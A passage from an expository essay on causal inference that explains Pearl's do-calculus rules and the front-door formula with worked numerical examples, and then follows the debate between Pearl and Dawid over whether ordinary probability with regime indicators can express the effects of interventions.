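| Z influences treatment | 0.438 | 0.636 |
| Treatment influences Z | 0.556 | 0.54 |

Lattimore and Rohde get the same four numbers. The do-operator turns a graph into a prediction but doesn't help in choosing the graph.

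### Intervention as an extra variable

Pearl's 1994 paper also has another description of the same operation, and it matters a great deal for the debate. Add a node F to the graph, with a single arrow from F to T. F can take the values idle, do(0) and do(1). When F is idle, T follows its usual probabilities given Z. When F is do(1), T is 1 whatever Z is, and when F is do(0), T is 0. Then

P(y | do(T = 1)) = P(y | F = do(1))

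and the right-hand side is ordinary conditioning, in a model with one more variable.

Conditioning on F gives different answers from conditioning on T. Suppose Z influences treatment. If a doctor meets a treated patient and nobody has interfered, the treatment is evidence about Z, and the probability that the patient has Z = 1 is 40/400, or 0.10. If she learns that somebody imposed the treatment, it is no longer evidence about Z, and the probability is 290/850, or 0.34, the same as for any patient.

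Strictly, F needs a probability distribution to count as a random variable. Pearl lets this distribution be arbitrary, and it never affects an answer because every calculation fixes the value of F. He described the two versions, deleting an equation and conditioning on an added node, as equivalent.

### The three rules

The truncated product is enough when the data include every direct cause of the treatment. It fails when one of those causes is hidden, because the factors that contain it cannot be estimated. The do-calculus is for such cases. Each of its rules replaces one expression with an equal one when a certain d-separation holds in the graph. The aim is to reach an expression without the do-operator.

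Y is the outcome, A is the set of variables that somebody has set, C is the set of variables that somebody has only observed, and B is the set of variables whose status the rule changes. A and C may be empty. Every proof starts from the fact that after somebody sets A, the remaining equations still form a model without cycles and with independent background terms. The graph of this model is the original graph without the arrows into A, so d-separation in that graph still guarantees independence.

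**Rule 1: ignoring an observation.**

P(y | do(a), b, c) = P(y | do(a), c)

if A and C d-separate Y from B in the graph without arrows into A. This needs no further proof, since it only applies the d-separation theorem to the altered model. If nobody has set anything, it is the familiar rule for dropping an irrelevant fact from a conditional probability.

**Rule 2: treating a setting as an observation.**

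P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), b, c)

if A and C d-separate Y from B in the graph without arrows into A and without arrows out of B.

To see why, suppose we add an intervention node F whose only arrow runs into B. Setting B to b and observing that B equals b differ only in the value of F, so the two sides are equal if Y is independent of F given A, B and C. Conditioning on B blocks any path from F that leaves B along an outgoing arrow, because the path is a chain at B. But if the path continues through another arrow into B, then B is a collider, and conditioning on B opens the path. So F can be related to Y only through a back-door path, meaning a path from B to Y that begins with an arrow into B. Deleting the arrows out of B leaves only these paths, and the condition requires A and C to block all of them.

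**Rule 3: dropping an action.**

P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), c)

if A and C d-separate Y from B in the graph without arrows into A and without arrows into those members of B that have nothing in C downstream of them.

The two sides again differ only in F, but the right side does not condition on B, so Y must be independent of F given A and C. A path from F forwards through B is open unless something further along blocks it. A path from F that turns back at B meets a collider there, which blocks it unless C contains something downstream of B. If C contains no such thing, only forward paths matter, and we can check them by deleting the arrows into B and seeing whether any open path still connects B to Y. If C does contain something downstream of B, the backward paths count as well and the arrows into B have to stay, which is why the condition needs its awkward last clause.

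The barometer from the discussion of Lewis illustrates the clause. The probability of a storm was 0.4, and 0.75 given a low needle. The weather moves the needle, not the reverse, so by Rule 3 the probability of a storm after somebody pushes the needle down is still 0.4. Now suppose an alarm rings whenever the needle is low. If the alarm rings and nobody has touched the barometer, the probability of a storm is 0.75. If it rings because somebody pushed the needle down, the probability is 0.4. Rule 3 therefore must not apply once we know the alarm is ringing. The clause prevents it from applying because the alarm is downstream of the needle, so the arrow from weather to needle stays in the graph and connects the two.

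For the 850 patients, the rules give the earlier answers in a line or two. If Z influences treatment,

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | do(t), z) P(z | do(t)) = Σ P(y | t, z) P(z), summing over z

Rule 2 justifies the change in the first factor because Z blocks the only back-door path, and Rule 3 justifies the change in the second because treatment has no influence on Z. If treatment influences Z instead, there is no back-door path, and Rule 2 turns P(y | do(t)) into P(y | t) in one step.

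Pearl's back-door criterion generalises the first case. A set of variables meets the criterion if none of them is downstream of the treatment and together they block every back-door path. The adjustment formula is then correct. Pearl showed that the criterion is equivalent to the ignorability assumption of the potential-outcomes approach, so researchers can check a diagram instead of making a judgement about unseen outcomes.

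The published proofs are short but not easy. Pearl credits the argument for Rule 3 to his co-author David Galles, and *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus* (2013) writes out all three proofs for beginners. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) tries to restate the rules using only elementary probability, and succeeds with Rules 1 and 2 but not Rule 3, which it calls "beyond our grasp". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* gives a version of the rules that may be easier, because the conditions for Rules 2 and 3 mention the intervention node directly.

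### What follows from the rules being theorems

The proofs of the do-calculus rules use only the axioms of probability, the d-separation theorem (a result about products of conditional probabilities) and the definition of do. The do-calculus therefore adds no axiom to probability theory, and in principle one could reach each of its conclusions by conditioning on intervention nodes in a larger model.

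This is a concession on the necessity claim. If a probability model may include nodes such as F, Pearl's own 1994 paper shows how to state the effect of an action in one, so the existence of the three rules can't be evidence that probability can't do this.

The language claim is unaffected, because the definition of do refers to the equations or the graph, and the observational distribution does not determine either. Pearl made this point against the economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto, who replaced P(y | do(x)) with ordinary conditioning in a second, hypothetical distribution. In *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"* (2013) he called the comfort of doing so "illusionary and short-lived", because nobody can construct the second distribution without causal information. The example of the 850 patients supports his point, since the same table leads to two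 different hypothetical distributions, depending on the graph. But Heckman and Pinto could accept all this and still prefer their notation. *Causal Inference*, a handbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon, uses another notation, with a double bar in place of do.

Pearl's 1994 paper gives two reasons for not adding every action to the model as a variable, as decision analysts did. He argued that this approach is only a procedure and lacks the semantics needed to derive the effects of actions symbolically, which becomes indispensable when some of the probabilities are missing. It is also inconvenient, because an engineer looking for a fault in a circuit could replace any component or connect a voltage to any point, and listing all these actions in advance would be tedious. A causal graph makes the list unnecessary, because it already implies what each action would do. The garden path network of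 section 1 has five two-valued variables, and leaving each one alone, setting it to 0 or setting it to 1 gives 3⁵ = 243 possible situations, each with its own distribution. The truncated product gives all 243 distributions from the same 11 numbers. I count this as the best early evidence for the usefulness claim, although the saving comes from assuming that each equation stays the same when others change, and a joint model with an intervention node on every variable could make the same assumption.

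### The front-door formula

In Pearl's main example, a hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome, so no adjustment will work, but the effect is still identifiable. T is smoking, Y is lung cancer, W is tar in the lungs, and U is an unrecorded gene that causes both nicotine craving and cancer. The arrows are U → T, U → Y, T → W and W → Y. The important assumptions are that there is no arrow T → Y, because smoking causes cancer only through tar, and no arrow U → W, because the gene affects tar only through smoking.

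Neither Rule 2 nor Rule 3 applies to P(y | do(t)) directly. The back-door path through U is open, and smoking does influence cancer. So the derivation starts by splitting on W, which is ordinary probability:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | do(t), w) P(w | do(t)), summing over w

1. P(w | do(t)) = P(w | t), by Rule 2. The only back-door path from T to W runs T ← U → Y ← W, and the collider at Y blocks it.
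2. P(y | do(t), w) = P(y | do(t), do(w)), by Rule 2 in reverse. Once somebody has set T, no back-door path leads from W to Y.
3. P(y | do(t), do(w)) = P(y | do(w)), by Rule 3. If somebody sets W as well, T has no remaining influence on Y.

What remains is the effect of tar on cancer, which is an easier problem because T is on record and blocks the back-door path W ← T ← U → Y. Split on T, writing t′ for its possible values so as not to confuse them with the chosen t:

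P(y | do(w)) = Σ P(y | do(w), t′) P(t′ | do(w)), summing over t′

4. P(t′ | do(w)) = P(t′), by Rule 3, because tar doesn't influence smoking.
5. P(y | do(w), t′) = P(y | w, t′), by Rule 2, because T blocks the back door.

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(w | t) [ Σ P(y | t′, w) P(t′) ], with the outer sum over w and the inner sum over t′

U has disappeared. Every probability on the right concerns recorded variables.

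An invented model makes it possible to check the formula against the truth. Let U be a fair coin. Let T = 1 with probability 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0, let W = 1 with probability 0.9 if T = 1 and 0.1 if T = 0, and let Y = 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.3W + 0.5U. Anyone who knows the model can compute the effect of setting T, because U then keeps its average of 0.5:

P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62

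P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.38

Among people who choose to smoke, U averages 0.8 instead, and the observed cancer rate is 0.1 + 0.27 + 0.4 = 0.77. Among those who choose not to, the rate is 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.23. The raw difference is 54 percentage points, while the real effect is 24.

A researcher who can't see U has only the cancer rates by smoking and tar:

| | No tar (W = 0) | Tar (W = 1) |
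|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers (T = 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Smokers (T = 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Half the population smokes, so the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 with tar and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 without it. The outer sum then weights these by how often smokers and non-smokers have tar:

With smoking: 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.62

Without smoking: 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.38

Both are exactly right. The difference of 0.24 is also the product of 0.8, the amount by which smoking raises the chance of tar, and 0.3, the amount by which tar raises the chance of cancer. This is Wright's multiplication along a path, which works here because the influences on Y are additive.

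The formula can give an effect the opposite sign from the correlation. Michael Nielsen, in *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?*, applies it to unrealistic figures that Pearl suggested, in which 85.25 per cent of smokers get cancer. The formula predicts a cancer rate of 45.25 per cent if everyone were made to smoke, below the population's 47.5 per cent, so in this example smoking slightly protects people.

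Did this need the do-calculus? No. Pearl's 1995 paper first gets the formula by algebra. The truncated product gives

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(w | t) Σ P(y | w, u) P(u), summing over w and u

P(u) equals Σ P(u | t′) P(t′). U is independent of W given T, so P(u | t′) = P(u | t′, w). Y is independent of T given W and U, so P(y | w, u) = P(y | t′, w, u). Summing the product of these two over u gives P(y | t′, w), which yields the front-door formula. Given the truncated product, this derivation uses only textbook probability. Pearl claimed that the symbolic route is "much more convenient", which is hard to dispute for larger graphs. His opening example concerns the effect of fumigants on oat yields, where farmers choose which plots to treat and nobody has measured last year's eelworms. The correct formula combines three eelworm counts, two of them taken after the fumigation.

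Statisticians had long advised against using measurements that the treatment may have changed, and Lindley and Novick gave similar advice. The front-door formula relies on such a measurement, tar, and relies just as much on the arrows missing from the diagram. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, commenting on the 1995 paper, praised the rules as a powerful computational scheme. They also observed that epidemiologists are so cautious about calling a risk factor a cause because there may be hidden common causes, and they considered this caution wise.

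### What "complete" covers

In 1995 Pearl didn't know whether his rules were enough to find every identifiable effect. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that they were, and Huang and Valtorta proved it independently in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006). The theorem covers every causal graph without cycles, with or without hidden variables, and every choice of treatment and outcome variables. If P(y | do(t)) is identifiable from the graph and the joint distribution of all the observed variables, some finite sequence of the three rules and ordinary probability steps turns it into an expression without do. *External Validity* (2015) also states the result for effects within an observed subgroup, P(y | do(t), z).

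An effect is identifiable from a graph if it is the same in every pair of models that fit the graph, have the same observational distribution and give every combination of observed values a positive probability. One such pair in which the effect differs is therefore enough to prove that it is not identifiable.

A small change to the smoking example supplies such a pair. If we allow that smoking might also cause cancer directly, we add an arrow T → Y. An arrow permits an influence without requiring one, so the invented model above still fits, with the new arrow having no effect. In a rival model, the gene has no effect on cancer. U, T and W behave as before, but Y = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.3W + 0.3T. For non-smokers this gives 0.2 without tar and 0.5 with it, and for smokers 0.5 and 0.8, which are the four rates in the table. The two models agree on every probability that a researcher without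 access to U could estimate. Yet under universal smoking the original model gives a cancer rate of 0.62, and the rival gives 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.3 = 0.77.

So no formula, program or amount of data can recover the effect once that arrow is in the graph. The researcher would have to measure something else, run an experiment or assume more. Huang and Valtorta's proof rests on an algorithm that either returns a formula for the effect or stops because the effect is not identifiable. They showed that the rules can reproduce the algorithm's steps. Nielsen reported that every attempt to apply the rules to the model without tar failed. Without completeness, he might simply have missed a derivation. Pearl says that the theorem gives researchers "the license to give up" and start looking for further assumptions.

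Those further assumptions are often about the shape of the equations, which the theorem does not restrict. Suppose a lottery offers some patients a drug. Of the patients offered it, 70 per cent take the drug and 50 per cent recover. Of the others, 20 per cent take it and 40 per cent recover. Hidden factors influence both who takes the drug and who recovers, but the lottery is random and affects recovery only through the drug. The drug's effect is not identifiable from this graph, and Pearl notes that one can only calculate bounds on it. But if the drug adds the same amount to everybody's chance of recovery, the effect can be calculated. The offer raised the share of takers by 0.5 and the recovery rate by 0.1, so the drug must add 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to each patient's chance of recovery.

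If we drop that assumption but suppose that nobody does the opposite of what the offer suggests, 0.2 is only the average effect among the half of patients whose behaviour depends on the offer. The 20 per cent who would take the drug anyway and the 30 per cent who never would may respond differently.

Heckman and Pinto called this a major limitation of causal graphs. Pearl replied that leaving the equations open was the point, and compared it to the Greeks' choice to construct figures with only a straightedge and compass. I think he is right that this isn't a fault in the theorem, but economists who are willing to assume a constant effect get answers that the three rules alone can't give.

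The theorem also assumes that researchers have the joint distribution of all the observed variables. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) gave what they describe as the first general definition of completeness, confirmed the 2006 results under it, and then examined the case where each dataset covers only some of the variables. In their example, a hidden factor influences K and L, K influences M, and L influences N. Separate studies have recorded K with L, K with N, and L with M, and the question is how M and N are jointly distributed.

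If each variable is +1 or −1 equally often, one correlation describes each pair. If K and L have a correlation of 0.2, and the other two recorded pairs have 0.1 each, then the correlation of M and N is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.05. If K and L are uncorrelated, so are the other pairs, and the answer is 0, but the formula gives 0/0. A derivation by the rules produces a single formula of sums, products and quotients that must work in every model that fits the graph. Kivva and colleagues proved that no such formula exists here, although the recorded pairs always determine the answer. The example involves no interventions, and the answer is an ordinary probability of two measured variables, so the limitation comes as much from the standard manipulations of probability as from the rules for do.

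## Pearl's case that probability is not enough, and Dawid's reply

In 1994 Pearl showed how to replace the do-operator with an extra node and ordinary conditioning. In his 2001 "half-Bayesian" paper, he still argued that probability is the wrong language for causes. His several arguments there support different claims.

Pearl writes that he became a Bayesian in 1971 because it seemed silly to ignore what we know, useful to state it as probabilities, and safe to do so, since enough data would correct any wrong probabilities. By 2001 he still thought it silly to ignore what we know, but he doubted that probabilities are a good way to state it, and he thought that data often fail to correct mistakes about causes.

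### Beliefs that data never correct

Pearl's central argument is that a probability distribution describes a system under fixed conditions. He compares it to an exact description of a solid object, from which you can work out how the object looks from any angle but not what happens if you squeeze it. Similarly, a doctor can use the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases to work out what to expect when she sees a symptom, but not whether suppressing the symptom would cure the disease, because the axioms of probability don't restrict how the distribution changes when someone intervenes.

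This is the language claim, and it holds as long as there is only one distribution. Statisticians often work with a family of distributions labelled by a parameter, and Pearl grants in a footnote that changing the parameter's value can represent some changes in conditions. He denies that it can represent fixing a variable at a certain value. But a statistician can add to the family a distribution in which everybody gets the treatment, and most of the reply to Pearl consists in doing so.

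Pearl also argues that causal assumptions are harder to test than statistical ones. A large enough sample will show whether blood pressure follows a bell curve, but no amount of weather records will show that mud does not cause rain. That takes an experiment, such as making mud and checking whether rain follows. Observational data can sometimes test several causal assumptions together. Pearl counts seven in the chain X → Y → Z, one for each missing arrow and each missing hidden common cause. Together they imply that X and Z are independent given Y, which observational data can test, but such data can't test any of the seven separately.

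Bayesians usually worry little about untested opinions, because the opinions matter less as data come in. Suppose two doctors disagree about how often treated patients recover. One starts as if she had seen one of two patients recover, so her estimate is 0.5. The other starts as if he had seen nine of ten recover, so his estimate is 0.9. After they see the 400 treated patients from section 1, of whom 216 recovered, their estimates are 217/402 and 225/410, or about 0.54 and 0.55.

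Now suppose the two doctors disagree about Z, the unnamed third fact about each patient. She is 90 per cent sure that Z influences treatment, and he is 90 per cent sure that treatment influences Z. Both graphs can fit any table of counts perfectly, so if each doctor expects the same counts under both graphs, data from 850 patients, or even 850 million, won't change how sure either of them is. She expects the recovery rate to be about 18 percentage points higher if everybody is treated than if nobody is, while he expects a gain of less than one point.

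Pearl is right about this, but his point supports only the data claim. Both doctors have expressed their causal opinions as probabilities, so the example can't show that probability is unable to express them. Pearl could answer that the probabilities are of graphs, which somebody had to introduce first.

According to Pearl, statisticians strongly resisted his conclusion that describing causes requires new notation. One leading statistician suspected the notation was metaphysics, and another insisted that "the calculus of probability is the calculus of causality".

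Later in the same paper, Pearl gives up most of the necessity claim he seemed to be defending. He writes that one could "easily" translate a causal graph into purely probabilistic formulae about hypothetical variables, and that Neyman and Rubin's approach won acceptance among statisticians in this way. He does not do so because, he argues, people judge mechanisms more reliably than unseen outcomes. To say in such formulae that symptoms do not cause a disease, a researcher would have to say that the probability of the disease had the symptoms been absent equals its probability had they been present.

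That argument supports the usefulness claim, but "The disease is just as common if somebody suppresses the symptoms" is easy enough to understand. Pearl has a stronger case with the conditional independences that potential outcomes require, such as ignorability.

### Lindley's question

Dennis Lindley and Novick declined to discuss causation in 1981. In 2002, Lindley reviewed Pearl's book *Causality* for the *International Statistical Review* under the title "Seeing and Doing", after the book's central distinction. He had raised his doubts with Pearl in letters two years earlier.

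At the start of the letters of June 2000, published on Pearl's website Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2000), Lindley noted that two sets of structural equations, with the variables in different orders, can produce the same joint distribution but give different answers about what happens when somebody controls a variable. "How do I decide which set is correct?" he asked. The same question arises for the 850 patients.

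Lindley also doubted that decisions need anything new. Bayesians analyse a decision by drawing a tree in which the decision maker chooses the branch at some forks and chance determines it at others. Lindley held that filling in the tree takes "nothing more than the joint distributions" and a measure of how good each result would be.

Pearl replied, again on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, that this isn't enough even if the table in Simpson's paradox summarises somebody's beliefs instead of frequencies. Those beliefs are about which facts go together, whereas the tree requires beliefs about what follows from a choice. He borrowed a joke from the philosopher Brian Skyrms that anyone who confuses the two should avoid doctors to reduce their chance of being seriously ill.

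Lindley (2000) agreed in *CAUSALITY*, a letter of 3 July, and said he had not appreciated the point before. He wrote that it is easy to see which probabilities a tree needs but harder to see how anyone might assess them. He did not see how causality completely resolves this, and added that exchangeability doesn't either.

Pearl answered with two arguments. The first is that people must derive decision trees from a more compact representation than the trees themselves. The same few variables can appear in a huge number of trees, depending on their order and on which of them somebody controls, and nobody remembers them all. A robot with a causal graph and one joint distribution could build every tree on demand.

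His other argument is about consistency, on which Bayesians pride themselves. A person's beliefs about actions ought to fit her beliefs about observations. For example, P(y | do(t)) can never be smaller than P(y, t). For the 850 patients, P(y, t) is 0.25, the lower limit from section 2, so a doctor who puts the probability of recovery at 0.2 if everyone were treated is contradicting herself. Probabilities derived from a causal graph obey such restrictions automatically.

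Both are good arguments for the usefulness claim. Neither requires the do-operator, since potential outcomes were enough to find that limit.

### Conditioning on an action

Skyrms' joke depends on conditioning on the wrong event. Suppose that 20 per cent of people go to the doctor this month, and that 10 per cent of them are seriously ill, against 1 per cent of those who stay at home. If a person learns that her neighbour went to the doctor, she should put his chance of serious illness at 10 per cent. If she learns that he went because of a coin toss, she should put it at the population average, 2.8 per cent. Both figures are ordinary conditional probabilities.

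In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used this distinction to reinterpret a dispute among philosophers. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what one should expect on learning that one has performed it, while causal decision theorists judge it by what it would cause. They disagree when a choice is evidence of something it doesn't cause, as with the doctor's patients. Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute depends on the difference between conditioning on an event E and conditioning on an action I that brings E about.

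Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes the view that causal and evidential decision theorists share the same principles of choice but disagree about whether an intervention occurs when somebody decides. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives an ordinary example of an intervention, in which an experimenter pays people to take a pill. Other people take the pill out of concern for their health, but these people take it for the money, so their taking it is no longer evidence that they are health-conscious. It can be hard to tell whether one's own decision is an intervention, but that is a factual question about the decider, not a mathematical one.

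Conditioning on I amounts to conditioning on the node F from section 3, which Pearl introduced in 1993. Philip Dawid, a statistician at Cambridge, built a theory of causal inference on this idea.

### Three regimes and one table

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, calls most of what is known as causal inference "assisted decision making". A person has to choose an action and wants to use records of what happened to other people. She needs only a probability distribution of the outcome for each available action, so that she can pick the action whose distribution she likes best.

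Dawid uses a regime indicator, F, to distinguish her situation from that of the people in the records. F has the same three settings as Pearl's node. It is 1 if somebody gives the patient the treatment, 0 if somebody withholds it, and idle if nobody interferes. Each setting, or regime, has its own joint distribution of Z, T and Y, and the value of T is certain when F = 1 or F = 0. The records all come from the idle regime, so they are useful only if something stays the same between regimes.

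Extended conditional independence is a way of saying what stays the same. The statement "Y does not depend on F given T and Z" means that a single function w supplies the conditional probabilities of Y in every regime:

P(y | t, z, F = f) = w(y, t, z)

for every regime f and every combination of t and z that can occur in it. The definition doesn't require F to have probabilities. As *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) explains it, conditioning on a regime just means calculating with that regime's distribution.

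If Z is the patient's sex, two such statements are plausible. Z does not depend on F, because giving people a drug doesn't change their sex. And Y does not depend on F given T and Z, because among patients of the same sex with the same treatment, it makes no difference to recovery how they came to have it. The adjustment formula follows in three steps. Within the regime F = t, ordinary probability gives

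P(y | F = t) = Σ P(y | z, F = t) P(z | F = t), summing over z

In that regime everybody has treatment t, so adding this fact to the condition changes nothing:

= Σ P(y | t, z, F = t) P(z | F = t)

By the two independence statements, both factors are the same in the idle regime:

= Σ P(y | t, z, F = idle) P(z | F = idle)

Every probability in the last line can be obtained from the records, provided that each group of patients with the same Z includes some who had treatment t. For the 850 patients, the three regimes look like this.

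| | Nobody interferes (F = idle) | Everybody treated (F = 1) | Nobody treated (F = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with Z = 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Share treated, Z = 0 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| Share treated, Z = 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery if treated, Z = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Recovery if treated, Z = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – |
| Recovery if untreated, Z = 0 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| Recovery if untreated, Z = 1 | 0.8 | – | 0.8 |
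| Recovery overall | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Only the shares of treated patients differ between regimes, so they account for the entire difference in overall recovery. The truncated product formula reflects this by deleting the factor for T and keeping the others unchanged.

If Z is blood pressure at the end of the study, it may well depend on F, and it is plausible to assume instead that Y does not depend on F given T alone. Then P(y | F = t) equals P(y | t), the raw recovery rate. As with the two graphs, we can't tell from the records which assumption is true, so Dawid's method does not change the data claim.

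### Is F a random variable?

Dawid gives F no probability distribution because the decision maker chooses its value. Pearl gave his version of F an arbitrary distribution, and the derivation above holds either way.

A difference appears when a question does not specify the regime. If each regime has a probability of one third, a treated patient about whom we know nothing else recovers with probability (216 + 541)/(400 + 850), or 0.61. If the idle regime has a probability of 98 per cent and the other two have 1 per cent each, the answer is 0.54. Both numbers depend on a guess about how often somebody interferes as well as on facts about the drug, so neither is useful to a doctor.

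Without a distribution for F, the model is a collection of distributions, one for each value of F. Statisticians used such collections long before the debate about causes. Outside Bayesian statistics, the unknown success rate of a drug is a fixed number without a probability distribution. A summary of the data is sufficient if the distribution of the data given the summary does not depend on that number. This condition has the same form as Dawid's statements about F, and *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) lists both sufficiency and causality as ideas that extended conditional independence covers.

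Whether this is plain probability theory depends on how many regimes there are. The usual rules for independence are theorems about variables that have a joint distribution. For example, if X is independent of Y and W together, it is independent of Y alone. The regime indicator F has no distribution, so strictly the theorems don't cover it. With three regimes, we can assign each one any positive probability. An independence statement then holds in the extended sense exactly when it holds in the ordinary sense, so all the ordinary theorems apply.

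This doesn't work if F can be any dose in a continuous range, because no distribution gives every one of those doses a positive probability. Constantinou and Dawid proved most of the rules directly for such cases. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021), which develops a stronger notion, notes that they proved one rule only under further conditions, such as a discrete set of regimes, and left the general case open. Symmetry, the rule that if X is independent of Y then Y is independent of X, also holds only in a restricted form, because F can't come first.

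In his 2014 survey *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid described his approach as "a very small extension to standard statistical methods". That seems fair for continuous doses, but for a treatment that people either get or don't, his approach does not extend those methods.

This counts against the necessity claim but not the language claim. F is idle in every record, so the distribution of the observed variables doesn't define the effect of F = 1. Like Pearl, Dawid needs a symbol for something outside the records, but Dawid's symbol obeys the existing rules.

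### Interventions on some variables only

The *Journal of Causal Inference* published Dawid's paper in 2021, and two critics replied in 2022. Dawid wanted to explain when we can assume that probabilities stay the same across regimes. Like Lindley and Novick, he relies on exchangeability, but he adds a variable for the treatment a patient would take if nobody interfered. Even when someone else decides her treatment, the one she would have taken may still be a clue to her health. Ignorability means that, once we know which treatment she received, the one she would have taken gives no further information about her outcome.

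Shpitser (2022), a computer scientist who had worked with Pearl to prove that the do-calculus is complete, was sympathetic but puzzled by some of Dawid's choices. He pointed out that many studies aim to establish a fact of scientific interest and support no particular decision. He also asked why Dawid used graphs at all, since nothing in the approach seemed to require them.

In his reply to Shpitser, published under the same title as his paper, Dawid (2022) said that his approach is based on statements about what stays the same, not on graphs, and that the consequences of these statements follow by algebra. Some sets of statements cannot be represented by a graph. He granted that the point about decisions was fair, but said that it applied equally to the rival frameworks. The same algebra can also be used to carry a finding from one hospital or city to another, with F labelling the place.

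Shpitser was most interested in a feature he liked, which is that Dawid includes an F only where somebody could really intervene, whereas Pearl's framework usually lets one set any variable in the graph. This matters for the front-door formula, which section 3 derived for smoking, tar and cancer. The do-calculus derivation involved setting the tar in people's lungs, though nobody knows how to do this without changing whether they smoke.

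Shpitser derived the formula with an intervention on smoking alone, and Dawid, drawing on earlier work with Vanessa Didelez, gave another proof. Let F say whether somebody sets smoking, T. Dawid assumes that the gene U does not depend on F, that tar W does not depend on U or F given T, and that cancer Y does not depend on T or F given U and W. Within the regime F = t,

P(y | F = t) = Σ P(y | u, w, F = t) P(w | u, F = t) P(u | F = t), summing over w and u

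The three assumptions replace each factor with one from the idle regime:

= Σ P(w | t) Σ P(y | u, w) P(u), with the outer sum over w and the inner sum over u

The rest is the algebra from section 3, which removes U. No line refers to anybody setting the amount of tar.

Shpitser's own proof replaces the gene with each person's own choice, meaning whether she would smoke if left alone. He warned that one step in it is easy to get wrong. A person's own choice doesn't depend on F, but it can once we know whether she has tar in her lungs. In the invented model from section 3, 90 per cent of people with tar are smokers by choice when nobody interferes. If somebody makes everyone smoke, the figure is 50 per cent, because having tar is no longer evidence of what a person would have chosen. So extended independence takes some care, as Dawid himself says.

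Shpitser also solved a harder problem, in which K influences M, M influences T and T influences Y, while hidden factors link K to T and K to Y. The usual solution sets M first and then T. Shpitser instead divides the joint distribution by P(m | k), which is plain arithmetic and doesn't assume that M can be set. He added that finding such derivations in general is "not entirely obvious" when only some interventions are allowed. The do-calculus has a practical advantage here, because its three rules are enough to search for an answer if one pretends that every variable can be set. Dawid said he would not object to an artificial intervention variable if it helped.

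Thomas Richardson and James Robins continued the discussion in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023). Dawid replied in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2024), comparing his approach with theirs, which puts potential outcomes into the graph.

### How people store what they know about causes

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, granted that once F replaces the do-operator, Dawid's framework has "all the capabilities" of the do-calculus. He thought the framework excluded counterfactual questions, which Dawid distrusts anyway. But for questions about the effects of actions, Pearl and Dawid no longer disagree about what probability can express.

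Pearl objected that F is redundant and only adds clutter, because a researcher can't write down the independence statements about F without already knowing which way the causal arrows point. Two graphs may imply the same independences among the recorded variables but require different statements about F. He said he had dropped his own version of F soon after 1993 for this reason.

In his reply to Pearl, Dawid (2022) agreed about the two graphs and gave a simpler pair. In F → T → Y, the outcome does not depend on F given T, while in F → T ← Y it does not depend on F at all. The second graph fits the barometer from section 2, with the needle as T and the weather as Y, because pushing the needle down leaves the chance of a storm at 0.4. Dawid said that he starts with a graph that contains F and does not add F to one already drawn. In his view, Pearl's graphs also contain an F for every variable,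 but Pearl leaves them out of the drawing.

So the two men use the same mathematics, and only the claim about usefulness is still in dispute. Pearl thinks the answer depends on how people store causal knowledge. He wrote that after 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still could not look at a list of four independence statements and be sure that nothing was missing. He never had this trouble with a graph. He may not know whether an arrow belongs in the graph, but he can see whether the graph represents what he does know, such as that roosters do not cause the sunrise.

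Dawid replied that it is "really not that hard", since each statement has a plain verbal meaning. This is convincing for a single statement. "The sun rises at the same time whether or not somebody silences the rooster" is a statement about F, and it is easy to understand. Pearl's worry about a whole list is harder to dismiss, because a list gives no sign that somebody forgot a line, whereas a drawing shows whether each pair of variables has an arrow. Dawid himself told Shpitser that graphs, where they exist, are much easier to understand than "the stark algebra". Still, Pearl's evidence is mostly his own experience, and an experiment in which researchers tried both notations would be stronger evidence.

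Dawid's explicit F has its own advantage, which is that it requires weaker assumptions. Suppose that the records of the drug lottery in section 3 don't show who won, only the colour of the envelope in which each patient received the result. Of the patients with green envelopes, 90 per cent were winners, and of those with white ones, 10 per cent. The share of patients who took the drug is then 0.65 with a green envelope and 0.25 with a white one, and the recovery rates are 0.49 and 0.41. If the drug adds the same amount to every patient's chance of recovery, that amount is (0.49 − 0.41)/(0.65 − 0.25) = 0.2, the same as before.

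Dawid's graph can have an arrow from the colour of the envelope to taking the drug even though the colour doesn't make anybody take it. He attaches an F only to taking the drug, and he says explicitly that the arrow from the instrument (here the colour) need not be causal. Someone who reads every arrow causally would have to draw a different graph, with the lottery result as a hidden common cause of the colour and taking the drug. That is easy enough if one knows about the lottery, but otherwise Dawid's graph is safer.

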